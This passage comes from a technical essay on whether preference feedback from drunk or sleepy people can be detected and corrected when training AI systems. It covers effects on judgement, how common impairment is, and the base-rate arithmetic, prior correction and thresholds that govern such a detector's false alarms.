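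The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.35 for cruelty and 0.46 for impurity. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.46 means a randomly chosen sober person would score higher than a randomly chosen drinker about 63% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.63. The classifier that detected alcohol on the Swiss test track had an AUC of 0.84, so alcohol seems to be much easier to detect from a person's driving than from their moral judgement.

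Even these differences may not come from the alcohol. The placebo group averaged 6.03 for cruelty, almost the same as the drinkers, so believing one has had a drink may be enough to produce them. Only the impurity result survived the strictest correction for multiple tests, and the researchers had not included the impurity scale in their preregistered plan.

There is less evidence on how impairment affects social evaluation. In *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, Francis, Gummerum and colleagues (2019) gave 48 people a placebo or one of two doses of alcohol. At the higher dose, people responded less appropriately to the emotions on other people's faces, but their moral judgements did not change significantly. If that result holds, a drunk user might be worse at judging whether a chatbot's reply was kind than whether its advice was ethical.

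The most recent evidence on sleepiness comes from Dickinson's *Nighttime Ethics* (2026), in which 105 people made the same moral choices between 3 and 5 in the afternoon and between 3 and 5 in the morning. They were much sleepier at night, averaging 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.0 in the afternoon. In one task, they could lie about a die roll at the experimenter's expense. In another, they could lie about coin flips and take money from another participant. The third was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley threatened other participants' payments.

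Choices in the trolley task and lying that cost another participant money were about the same at night. Reports of the best-paid die roll became more common, but that measure was exploratory, and the average payoff people claimed from the die did not rise significantly. With 105 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so smaller changes remain possible.

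However, people took longer to make the trolley choices at night, so a detector based on response time could have flagged them even though their choices had not measurably changed. In the gambling experiment, risk-taking changed but decision times did not. Speed and judgement can therefore change independently. A later section describes online workers who were slower but still passed quality checks.

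These experiments don't test people on finding an error in a long technical answer, the task in which impairment would probably do the most harm. Davis-Stober and colleagues call it well known that alcohol impairs several of the mental abilities needed for sound decisions. Someone whose values remain stable after three drinks can still miss a bug in a program.

### Noisier, shifted and unchanged choices

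Impairment may make a person's choices noisier, shift them in one direction, or leave them unchanged. Suppose response A is one unit more accurate than response B, and B is one unit more flattering than A. When sober, a rater cares only about accuracy and has a rationality parameter β of 1. The table shows what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts if drinking lowers the rater's β to 0.2, or if it leaves β at 1 but makes the rater value flattery twice as much as accuracy. The last column assumes the rater sees the same pair twice in the same state and does not remember the first answer.

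| Rater's choices | Reward gap (A − B) | β | Picks A | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 1 | 1 | 73% | 61% |
| Drunk, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 73% | 61% |
| Drunk, noisier | 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| Drunk, shifted | −1 | 1 | 27% | 61% |

A rater whose choices have shifted prefers the wrong response but is as consistent as a sober rater, so a detector based on inconsistency would miss them. It might catch a rater whose choices have become noisier, but noise is the lesser problem because it averages out with more data.

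Even noise takes a lot of data to recognise. Someone who picks at random when comparing three responses in pairs produces a circular chain only 25% of the time. If the responses are one unit of reward apart, a rater with a β of 1 produces one 13% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.2 does so 24% of the time. To tell these raters apart, a developer would need many sets of three responses compared by the same person in the same state. A developer could get that much data from a paid rater, but not from a user who occasionally clicks on a heart.

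A developer could look for a shift by asking a person the same question once when they are sober and once when they are drunk. In the example, the two answers would agree only 39% of the time. But the developer would already have to know when the person was drunk.

### Whether the sober judgement is the right standard

Suppose someone reliably picks a detailed answer at noon and a three-line answer at two in the morning. On one view, the noon choice is the person's real preference and the late-night choice distorts it.

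The best argument for this view is that the sober person can usually see what the drunk one missed. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues describe the theory of alcohol myopia, in which alcohol focuses attention on what is immediate and reduces awareness of what is more distant. If that is right, a drunk person's judgement leaves out considerations they would count when sober. People often act on this themselves, for example by handing over their car keys before drinking. Undistorted judgement also seems fairly stable. Gawronski and Ng cite research in which American online workers answered moral dilemmas twice, a month apart. Their sensitivity to consequences correlated at 0.81 across the two sessions, and their sensitivity to moral rules at 0.84.

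People may not have a single sober and rested judgement. In the gambling experiment, participants seem to have taken different risks depending on whether the session suited their body clock, even though nobody had to drink or stay up all night. If a morning person's choices at 10 pm count as impaired, so does much ordinary feedback. Sober people also have reasons to hide what they think. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues suggest that alcohol may have made their participants less likely to give socially desirable answers. If so, part of the difference they measured was due to candour.

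The opposing view is that a tired or ill person's preferences may reflect real needs of that state. Castillo and colleagues interpret their result this way, as a state-dependent preference rather than a failure of rationality. Someone with a migraine who prefers a short, plain answer is probably right about what they can use. People will go on consulting chatbots when they are tired and ill, so a developer who discards their feedback will end up with a system that suits rested readers. Bodily need can even make preferences clearer. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose more consistently between foods when they were hungry.

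But a consistent preference can still be mistaken. "Rational" in these experiments means only that the choices do not contradict one another, a standard that worms can meet. The gambling experiment found no evidence that sleepy people needed more risk, and their expected winnings were not significantly different. A simple answer can also be wrong even when a tired person needs one. If an exhausted parent prefers a confident reply with the wrong dose of medicine because it is easier to read, the preference is useful evidence about layout but not about whether the dose is correct.

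The case for respecting a tired person's preferences is therefore strongest for length, tone and format. Where a response can be factually wrong, it is much easier to defend relying on the judgment people would make when sober and rested. A single click on the better response combines judgments of accuracy and style. A developer could ask about accuracy and readability separately, and discount only impaired people's answers about accuracy. Alternatively, the developer could keep all the feedback, record each person's likely state, and learn what tired people prefer. For this to help, the finished system would still need to detect tiredness in ordinary users.

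## Surveys of how often people give feedback while impaired

No published study appears to have measured how often people are drunk, drugged or short of sleep when they give feedback to an AI system. The closest evidence on paid raters comes from people who answer online questionnaires for money, sometimes on the same marketplaces where AI companies recruit. Surveys of employees provide some evidence on shift work. Breath tests of drivers show how drinking varies with the hour, which probably matters more for product users than for paid raters.

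A detector scores one piece of feedback at a time, so a developer needs to know what share of the feedback comes from impaired people. Many surveys instead report the share of people who were impaired at least once in a month or a year, which can be far larger. If everyone worked drunk one day a year, the yearly figure would be 100%, even though each person would be drunk on fewer than one in 200 working days.

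### Online survey workers

Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, analysed answers from 848 Americans who complete surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They asked 425 of them what percentage of their time on the site they spent doing things that could spoil a study, and asked the other 423 the same about the average worker. They put similar questions to 84 participants in laboratory studies at the University of Chicago and to 98 members of the public in a Chicago research pool. The table gives the average answers.

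| Sample | Under the influence of alcohol or drugs (self) | Under the influence (others) | Sleepy (self) | Sleepy (others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 3.8% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 26.3% |
| Campus participants | 2.4% | 4.4% | 32.0% | 41.0% |
| Chicago public | 3.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 21.9% |

These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. People chose one of ten ranges, from 0–10% to 91–100%, and the researchers scored each answer at the bottom of its range, so someone who was drunk for one survey in twelve counted as never drunk. Scoring each answer at the top of its range would raise the online workers' average from 3.8% to almost 14% for intoxication, and from 12.2% to about 22% for sleepiness. For intoxication, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Every range above the lowest was scored as 11% or more, so an average of 3.8% means that at least 65%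 of the workers chose the lowest range, and many of them presumably never work drunk.

Careless answers can inflate a small figure like this 3.8%. Someone who clicked on the ranges at random would average about 46%, so if 8% of people did that, they alone would produce an average of 3.8%. But the same workers reported spending only 0.8% of their time using more than one account, and random clicking would have raised that figure just as much. Random clicking can therefore explain at most about 0.8 of the 3.8 percentage points.

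Dishonesty would lower the figure, since workers might hide their drinking for fear of losing future work. For this reason, Necka and colleagues asked workers about other people. They expected workers to base their guesses on their own behaviour but to have less motive to make themselves look good.

The resulting 12.7% is weak evidence because workers cannot see whether other workers are drunk. The respondents were also experienced workers with approval ratings of at least 95%, who may have thought, perhaps correctly, that the average worker behaves worse than they do. Necka and colleagues treat findings that appear only in the answers about others as preliminary. It seems reasonable to use 3.8% as a central estimate for this group and 12.7% as a pessimistic one.

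People have less reason to hide sleepiness, and they reported much more of it. The campus participants said they were sleepy for almost a third of their time in studies. That may only reflect students' bad sleeping habits, but they also had to turn up at a booked time, whereas online workers can wait until they feel awake. If booked times contributed to the sleepiness, raters on fixed shifts could be sleepier than raters who choose their own hours.

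### Substance use just before a session

People can probably report what they took in the past few hours more accurately than they can estimate their average use over months of work. In *Naturalistic Substance Use Before/During MTurk Research Participation*, Almog, Hone and colleagues (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether they had used any substance in the three hours before a survey or while answering it. Workers reported use in 35.7% of 527 sessions. Cigarettes were the most common substance (21.1% of sessions), followed by cannabis (11.6%) and alcohol (5.1%).

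These rates are close to an upper limit for ordinary raters, because the researchers recruited only people who regularly used alcohol, cannabis, cigarettes or opioids. Drinkers qualified only if they had drunk at least ten times in the past month. Even among people whose main substance was alcohol, only 10.8% of sessions followed a drink.

Recent substance use does not necessarily mean intoxication. Smoking a cigarette does not make a person drunk, and someone who had one beer two and a half hours earlier may have little alcohol left in their blood. Almog and colleagues say they could not determine how intoxicated their participants were, if at all, because they did not analyse doses or ask about timing, body weight or food.

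In the first session, people who had recently used a substance took 11.3% longer to finish than those who had not, averaging about 28.5 minutes against just under 26. The two groups failed a quality check about equally often (15.7% of recent users against 14.4% of the others). The checks included instructions to remember a word and questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the person would prefer nothing now or $100 in a month. The researchers had already removed nine people who failed two or more checks, but only one of them had recently used a substance, so removing them did not hide a higher failure rate among recent users.

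The difference in speed would make a poor detector. The paper's test statistic for completion times implies an AUC of only 0.62, and some of the recent users may have been slow because they stopped to light a cigarette.

The people who had used something also differed from the rest in ways unrelated to that day's use. They were younger (36.6 years old on average, compared with 40.0), had lower incomes, and were less likely to have a bachelor's degree (26%, compared with 59%). They were also more inclined to take a smaller sum of money now over a larger one later, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age, education, income and usual substance use. A developer who saw only the raw difference could easily have attributed it to the substance.

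Of the 79 people who had used a substance before the first session and came back for a second, 57 had also used one before the second. A developer building a detector that compares people with their own past behaviour would usually have been wrong to treat either session as these people's sober baseline, although many of them had used only tobacco.

In *High in the Cloud*, Hone, Almog and colleagues (2024) surveyed 790 American workers aged 18 to 34 on Prolific, another marketplace for online studies, without selecting them for substance use. In the three hours before answering, six (0.8%) had drunk alcohol and 58 (7.3%) had used cannabis. Ten (1.3%) drank or used cannabis during the survey.

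Most of the six drinkers reported only one or two drinks, so perhaps one person in the sample was clearly drunk. The number impaired by cannabis is harder to estimate. The most common amount was an eighth of a gram, and about a tenth of the sample used cannabis every day, so some of the 58 had probably built up a tolerance.

The survey's timing lowers the alcohol figure, because everyone finished between mid-morning and early evening, almost all of them on weekdays. The odds of having drunk or used cannabis that day were nearly five times as high on the one Saturday, but only 19 people took part then, and the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.7 to 14. The advertisement said the survey would ask about drinking habits, which may have attracted some drinkers and put off others.

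### Alcohol and drugs at work

Some paid raters have regular hours and a manager, which makes them more like employees than survey takers. *15 Percent Work Under Influence of Alcohol* (Weaver, 2006) describes a telephone survey of 2,805 employed Americans by Michael Frone, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo. The title overstates the result, because the 15% includes anyone who had a drink at lunch or came to work with a hangover in the past year. Only 1.7% said they had worked under the influence of alcohol, while 7.1% had drunk during the workday and 9.2% had worked with a hangover.

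Of those who drank during the workday, 62% did so less than once a month, 24% monthly and 14% weekly. If these answers correspond to 6, 12 and 52 days a year, the average is about 14 days. Assuming 240 working days a year, drinking would then occur on about 0.4% of all workers' working days. The headline figure of 15% is nearly forty times as high, although it also includes hangovers, which may impair people too.

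More recent data suggest higher rates among younger workers. *Substance Use Right Before or During Work Among the Young US Workers* (Oh, Park and Al‐Hashemi, 2025) analysed a national sample of 5,465 workers aged 30 to 35, surveyed in 2015–16. In the month before the survey, 5.9% had used alcohol right before or during work and 3.1% had used marijuana. The rate for any substance was 8.9%, both overall and among office and administrative staff, whose work is probably closest to a rater's.

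These are monthly figures, so the share of working days affected must be lower. The difference may be smaller for cannabis, because people who used it at work had used it on an average of 26 days in the past month. *Workplace and non-workplace cannabis use* notes that using cannabis before or at work is fairly uncommon among workers as a whole, but that about one in four workers who use cannabis do it. A developer with regular raters might therefore find that a few people account for most of the cannabis-affected feedback.

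Oh and colleagues found that 15.2% of evening workers and 13.1% of night workers had used a substance right before or during work, compared with 8.1% of day workers. Frone's survey also found that people on evening, night and irregular shifts were more likely to drink before work. Both surveys compare different kinds of people, so they do not show that moving a rater to the night shift would make them drink. But they suggest that a company with raters working around the clock should expect more intoxication than Hone and colleagues found in the daytime.

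### Product users and the time of day

People who click thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply may be at home on a Saturday night with no employer to worry about, so surveys of paid workers are a poor guide to how often they are impaired. The best evidence on how intoxication varies by hour comes from studies of drivers.

*2013–2014 National Roadside Study of Alcohol and Drug Use by Drivers* (Ramirez, Berning and colleagues, 2016) reports breath tests of 9,455 drivers at randomly selected places across the United States. On Friday during the day, 1.1% of drivers had alcohol on their breath, compared with 8.3% on Friday and Saturday nights (10 pm to midnight and 1 to 3 am). The share at or above the legal limit of 0.08% was 0.4% during the day and 1.5% at night.

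These measurements don't depend on people reporting their own drinking accurately, but drivers are an imperfect stand-in for chatbot users. People who plan to drink have a good reason not to drive, so alcohol is probably more common among people using a phone at home at midnight than among drivers.

The overall prevalence for a product depends on when people use it. If a tenth of an app's feedback arrived on weekend nights and its users drank like these drivers, about 1.8% of all its feedback would come from people with some alcohol in their blood and about 0.5% from people over the limit. The figures would be higher for an app used mainly for late-night conversation and probably lower for a coding assistant for office workers.

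A developer could use the time of day as evidence, since it is easy to record. It would be a poor detector on its own, because more than nine in ten of the weekend-night drivers had not been drinking. People are also more likely to be sleepy at 2 am, so it would be hard to distinguish drinking from sleepiness by the hour alone.

### Careless answers from heavier drinkers

Heavier drinkers seem to give more careless answers, so a developer might hope to look for carelessness instead of determining who is drunk. *Careless Responding in Online Studies Is Associated With Alcohol Use* (Jones, Gillespie and colleagues, 2023) combined 13 datasets with 12,237 participants, most of whom had faced attention checks such as a question about when they last flew to Mars. Eleven of the datasets also included scores on the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test, a questionnaire about drinking that is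 scored from 0 to 40.

People who scored above 7, which indicates hazardous drinking, had 2.21 times the odds of answering carelessly. If 10% of lighter drinkers answered carelessly, for example, about 20% of hazardous drinkers would. The odds ratio was 3.43 for scores above 15 (harmful drinking) and 3.63 for scores above 19 (probable dependence).

The questionnaire measures habitual drinking, so these results do not show that anyone was drunk during the study. Heavy drinkers may pay less attention even when sober. Jones and colleagues point out that the link could also be partly an artifact, because people who click at random on the drinking questionnaire will score about 20 on average, which suggests alcoholism.

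The careless participants averaged 15.8 and the rest averaged 10.0. Random clicking would account for the whole difference if 58% of the careless group had done it and the rest of that group drank no more than the other participants. The careless group's scores were spread more evenly across the scale, as expected if some of them were clicking at random, but they did not match a purely random pattern.

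Carelessness is also much more common than drunkenness. Jones, Earnest and colleagues (2021) pooled 48 studies in *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* and found that researchers had flagged about 11.7% of participants as careless. Even if all the recent drinkers in Hone and colleagues' survey had answered carelessly, they would make up only about a fifteenth of a careless group that size. A check for carelessness may well be useful, but it would mostly catch sober people, and deleting the flagged answers could disproportionately remove habitual heavy drinkers.

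### Rare intoxication and common tiredness

A reasonable estimate is that about 1% of paid raters working during the day have recently been drinking. Including other drugs and other hours might raise the share who are intoxicated to about 4%, and 13% is a defensible pessimistic estimate. For product users, the roadside tests suggest that 1 to 2% have some alcohol in their blood, averaged over a typical week, and 8% or more do on weekend nights. Sleepiness is several times as common, affecting between 12% and 26% of online workers and perhaps a third of people who have to work at a set time. All of these figures are American, and none comes from people comparing AI responses.

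Detecting intoxication therefore means finding rare cases. A developer who deleted all the feedback from drunk people would lose very little data, so the main loss is feedback from sober people whom the detector flags by mistake. If 1% of feedback came from drunk people, about one in thirteen flags from the hypothetical detector described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, would be correct. For a state that affected 12%, about half would be correct.

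False alarms are a smaller part of the problem with tiredness. Even a perfect detector would flag between an eighth and a quarter of the feedback, which is a lot to discard given that sleepy people in the experiments on choice mostly judged much as they did when alert. There is also no agreed point at which tiredness becomes impairment. Unlike a breathalyser, which gives a number, the survey of online workers relied on each person's own idea of what "sleepy" meant.

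Developers can reduce fatigue among raters without detecting it, by limiting shift lengths or letting raters choose their hours, but they can't do this for product users. Detection research has also concentrated on intoxication, which is rarer than fatigue.

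## Why a detector that works in the laboratory raises many false alarms in use

The best version of the phone app in the vodka experiment had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 82.3%, according to one of the two pairs of figures published for it. Suppose a developer ran a detector this good on every preference comparison, and 3.8% of comparisons came from intoxicated people, the average that online workers reported for themselves. About five in six of the detector's flags would be false.

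The example assumes favorable conditions for the detector. The app needs about four minutes of tasks and several sober sessions from each person, and the experiment tested it only for impairment from alcohol.

### From sensitivity to positive predictive value

Bayes' rule converts sensitivity, the chance of a flag given impairment, into positive predictive value, the chance of impairment given a flag. If π is the prevalence, a randomly chosen comparison is impaired and flagged with probability sensitivity × π. It is unimpaired and flagged with probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). The positive predictive value is the impaired part of this total:

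PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Of 1,000 comparisons, 38 come from impaired people, and the detector flags 36 of them. The other 962 come from unimpaired people, and the detector flags 17.7% of those, or 170. About 83% of the 206 flags are therefore false.

The same detector gives very different results at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Where the figure comes from | Flags per 1,000 comparisons | Positive predictive value |
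|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Roughly the mix in the vodka experiment | 558 | 84% |
| 12.2% | Online workers' reports of being sleepy | 270 | 42% |
| 3.8% | Online workers' reports of being intoxicated | 206 | 17% |
| 0.5% | Estimate for product users over the legal driving limit | 181 | Under 3% |

The 12.2% row assumes a sleepiness detector as good as the alcohol app, which nobody has demonstrated.

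Between the last two rows, prevalence falls by a factor of almost eight, but flags fall only from 206 to 181, because most of them were already false at the higher prevalence. A developer who watched only the number of flags would hardly notice the drop in prevalence.

An unflagged comparison is much easier to interpret, because only about 2 of the 794 unflagged comparisons come from impaired people. The share that comes from unimpaired people, called the negative predictive value, is 99.7%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula. The detector raises this share only modestly, since 96.2% of all the comparisons come from unimpaired people.

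The share of flags that are true depends on which published figures are used, but it is low in each case. With the app's other reported pair, a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 91.2%, 28% of flags would be true. With the figures for a single sober baseline per person, a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 61.8%, only 8% would be true.

### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

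Even if the detector caught every impaired person, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 17% to 18%. Raising specificity would help far more, because with sensitivity unchanged, half the flags would be correct if specificity reached about 96.3%, which would cut the false alarm rate from 17.7% to 3.7%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so only about 2 records in 100,000 should raise an alarm. Even a detector that caught all of them would have to flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

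Intoxicated feedback is much more common than network intrusions, so a developer can tolerate a much higher false alarm rate than a network administrator can. Axelsson worried that a security officer who kept investigating false alarms would start ignoring the system, but that officer would at least have noticed them. If a developer instead deletes flagged feedback automatically, nobody investigates it, and the false alarms could continue for years.

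The specificity of 82.3% is also uncertain. It appears to mean that the app classified 28 of 34 sober sessions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 92%. Over that range, between 10% and 31% of flags would be correct, so even at the favourable end about seven in ten would be false. The interval also does not account for differences between the volunteers and everyone else.

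### Correcting a score for prevalence

Many detectors produce a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag, and a developer can adjust it for prevalence. A probability from a laboratory detector combines evidence from the person's behaviour with the share of impaired people in the training data. Prior correction takes out the laboratory share and puts in the share expected in use. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

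corrected odds = laboratory odds × (prior odds in use / prior odds in the laboratory)

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of drunk and sober sessions scores a session as 80% likely to be drunk, or odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds were 1 in the laboratory, but in use only 38 of every 1,000 sessions are drunk, so the prior odds are 38/962, or about 0.04. Multiplying 4 by 0.04 gives corrected odds of about 0.16, or a probability of 14%. The laboratory score would have to be about 96% for the corrected probability to reach 50%.

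In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) explained this correction, which they said was already well known, and extended it to cases where the new prevalence is unknown. In one test, they trained neural networks on equal numbers from two classes and applied them to data in which one class made up 10%. Correcting the outputs using the true share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

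On medical records in which 20% of people had diabetes, the same correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3%. Labelling everyone as not having diabetes would have been 80% accurate. Prior correction adjusts a detector's scores to match the actual base rate, but it doesn't change the order in which they rank people, so it can't make the detector better at telling drunk people from sober ones.

The laboratory score also has to be calibrated, meaning that the person was drunk in about 80% of the sessions scored at 80%. A developer could hardly check this with 14 volunteers. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) suggests that the check is worth making. In its experiments on text classifiers, calibrating on a development set, rather than correcting the prior, produced most of the improvement in calibration when prevalence changed.

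### When prior correction fails

The correction is exact only if drunk people in ordinary use have the same distribution of scores as the drunk volunteers, and sober people the same distribution as the sober volunteers. Only the proportions of the two groups may change, a condition researchers call label shift.

The assumption is doubtful for feedback, especially for the sober group, because sober users vary far more in health, tiredness and surroundings than the sober volunteers did. If a score of 80% were twice as common among sober users as among sober volunteers, but equally common among drunk users and drunk volunteers, the corrected probability would be about 7% instead of 14%.

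Medical tests often have this problem. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that specificity depends on what else is wrong with the people who don't have the disease, and that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in those who do. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate) was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. If 3.8% of each group had heart disease, 40% of positive results would be correct in the lower-pressure group and 13% in the higher-pressure group.

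Laboratory tests can also understate a detector's specificity. *The spectrum effect* also cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which accuracy varied with prevalence in about one case in three, and specificity tended to be higher where the disease was rarer. If intoxication followed that pattern, specificity would improve outside the laboratory. The vodka experiment gives some reason to hope so, because many of its "sober" sessions seem to have followed a drink or two. But its volunteers were healthier than the public, which should lower specificity in use. The net effect is hard to guess, so a developer would have to measure it.

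Testing a detector on new impaired people does not show how often it will raise false alarms when sober people behave in unfamiliar ways. Axelsson discusses a large American evaluation in which intrusion detectors caught far fewer unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones, but their false alarm rates did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. The alcohol experiments have a similar weakness, since they tested several doses but only a narrow range of sober behaviour.

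Even when the label shift assumption fails, correcting for prevalence is probably better than using the laboratory score unchanged. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies the correction to deciding whether a language model should trust a document it has been given, and shows that scores still move in the right direction when the assumption fails. On a dataset where it failed, calibration was best when the correction used the true prevalence, but remained poor.

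### Estimating prevalence from the flags

Prior correction needs a figure for prevalence, and the surveys offer only rough ones. A developer might hope to work it out from the detector's own flags. The flag rate is the sum of true and false flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

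In the example, the flag rate is 20.6%, so π = 0.029/0.762, or 3.8%, which is the correct value. However, the estimate depends heavily on the developer's assumed specificity. With the same flag rate, a specificity of 80.3% would give a prevalence of 1.2%, and a specificity of 84.3% would give 6.3%. A two-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about two and a half points because the formula divides the error by a number smaller than one. A worse detector makes that number smaller and the error in the estimate larger.

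The confidence interval for the app's specificity is much wider than two points. At the upper end of the interval, the estimated prevalence would be 14%. At the lower end, the calculated number of false alarms would exceed the total number of flags observed, so the estimate would be negative. Estimating prevalence to within one point either way would require roughly 9,000 independent sessions from people known to be sober, even if sensitivity and the flag rate were known exactly.

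*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a similarly small validation sample. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The evidence on the test's specificity came from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the estimate was hardly distinguishable from zero.

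A larger validation sample may still be too small if the condition is rare. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the raw counts. The test had been negative for 399 of 401 people known to be uninfected, but its specificity was still uncertain enough that all 50 positives could have been false alarms. Their interval for prevalence in the sample ran from 0% to 1.8%.

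A developer who has probability scores could use them to estimate prevalence, since they contain more information than flags. The method that Saerens and colleagues introduced starts with the laboratory prevalence as its estimate. It corrects every new score using the current estimate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimate settles. In the neural network test with a true share of 10%, this method gave 14.7% and the flag-based formula gave 18.1%. Both estimates erred toward the 50% share in the training data. Such an error could be serious for a state as rare as intoxication.

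Later researchers have improved the method without removing its main assumption. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) combined the method with a calibration step that removes systematic bias from the scores. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe that combination as the best of the earlier methods and report better results from updating the prevalence estimate one case at a time. They tested this on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. If sober users type differently from sober volunteers, all of these methods can overestimate the prevalence of drinking.

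A small sample of ordinary feedback from people known to be either sober or impaired would help more than a better formula. For instance, a developer could ask some paid raters to take breathalyser tests at random times and count the detector's errors on their work. This would measure the detector's specificity in ordinary use, though raters who agreed to the tests might drink less than those who refused.

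### A stricter threshold

Mariakakis and colleagues note that anyone using their app can move its threshold to trade sensitivity against specificity. They do not report the whole trade-off, so the table roughly estimates it using a standard model. In this model, drunk and sober people's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the published error rates. Prevalence stays at 3.8%.

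| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 93.9% | 82.3% | 36 | 170 | 17% |
| Stricter | 71% | 97.2% | 27 | 27 | 50% |
| Very strict | 30% | 99.87% | 11 | 1 | 90% |

The stricter threshold seems worthwhile because it avoids 143 false alarms and misses only nine more impaired comparisons. The people it still flags are probably the drunkest. The very strict threshold gives reliable flags but misses seven in ten impaired comparisons.

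These figures depend on the extreme end of the sober group's scores, where a small experiment provides very little data. If the app had raised no false alarms in 34 sober sessions, the actual false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 8%. A developer would need about 106 sober sessions with no false alarms to be confident of the stricter threshold's specificity, and about 2,300 for the very strict one. Real scores may also include more extreme values than a bell curve does, because a few sober people have a severe tremor or are typing with one hand.

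The right threshold also depends on how much harm each error does. If deleting a sober comparison is as harmful as keeping an impaired one, a developer should delete only comparisons with a corrected probability of impairment above 50%, which means a laboratory score above about 96%. If keeping an impaired comparison is five times as harmful, the threshold falls to a corrected probability of one in six, or a laboratory score of about 84%. The laboratory's own 50% threshold would make sense only if keeping an impaired comparison were about 25 times as harmful as deleting a sober one.

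### Repeated flags

Waiting for more evidence can also reduce false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for network security, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. A developer could similarly discount a session only after the detector had flagged it two or three times.

If errors were independent, requiring several flags in a row would work very well. A sober person would have a 17.7% chance of one false flag but only a 3.1% chance of two in a row, and 53% of double flags would be correct. With three flags in a row, 86% would be correct.

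But false alarms tend to recur in the same people. If someone's hands shake, they will still be shaking when the detector checks again ten minutes later. Suppose a tenth of sober people always trigger the detector, and the rest trigger it just often enough to keep the overall false alarm rate at 17.7%. The table compares this case with one in which false alarms are independent. Both cases assume that each person stays either sober or impaired throughout and that misses are independent.

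| Flags in a row | True if false alarms are independent | True if a tenth of sober people always trigger the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 53% | 25% |
| 3 | 86% | 25% |

In the last column, requiring a third flag adds nothing, because almost all the sober people still flagged after two are people the detector always flags. Requiring repeated flags would also concentrate the errors on these people. A sober person with a tremor might lose nearly all their feedback, while other sober people would lose almost none.

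Comparing people with their own past behaviour can solve part of this problem, because a permanent tremor would no longer count as a change. For a regular rater, a flag after a clean record is better evidence of impairment than a flag on every shift. However, the app's 82.3% specificity already includes an adjustment for each person's sober performance, so a developer can't count that improvement again. A personal baseline also wouldn't remove false alarms from temporary causes that last a whole session, such as a cold or a cramped seat on a train. Repeated checks during the session would repeat the same mistake.

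### A prior that varies with the hour and weekday

A developer could also vary the prevalence by time. In the American roadside tests, 1.1% of drivers had alcohol on their breath during the day on Friday, compared with 8.3% on Friday and Saturday nights. If chatbot users resembled those drivers, a laboratory score of 80% would become about 4% during the day and 27% on a weekend night. With the app's error rates, 6% of daytime flags and 32% of weekend-night flags would be correct.

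Those are upper estimates, because the app counted people as drunk only above a blood alcohol level of 0.04%, and many of the drivers were probably below that. If we count only the 1.5% of drivers who were over the legal limit at night, about 7% of flags would be correct.

This remedy takes almost no extra work and follows from Bayes' rule, but it assumes that only prevalence changes at night. Sober people are also sleepier then, and the vodka experiment did not test whether the app could tell sleepiness from drunkenness, so the app's specificity may be lower at 2 am. If specificity fell to 65% on weekend nights, only 20% of flags would be true at a prevalence of 8.3%, instead of 32%. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for each group when a test's accuracy differs between them, which here means validating the detector at night as well as in the afternoon.

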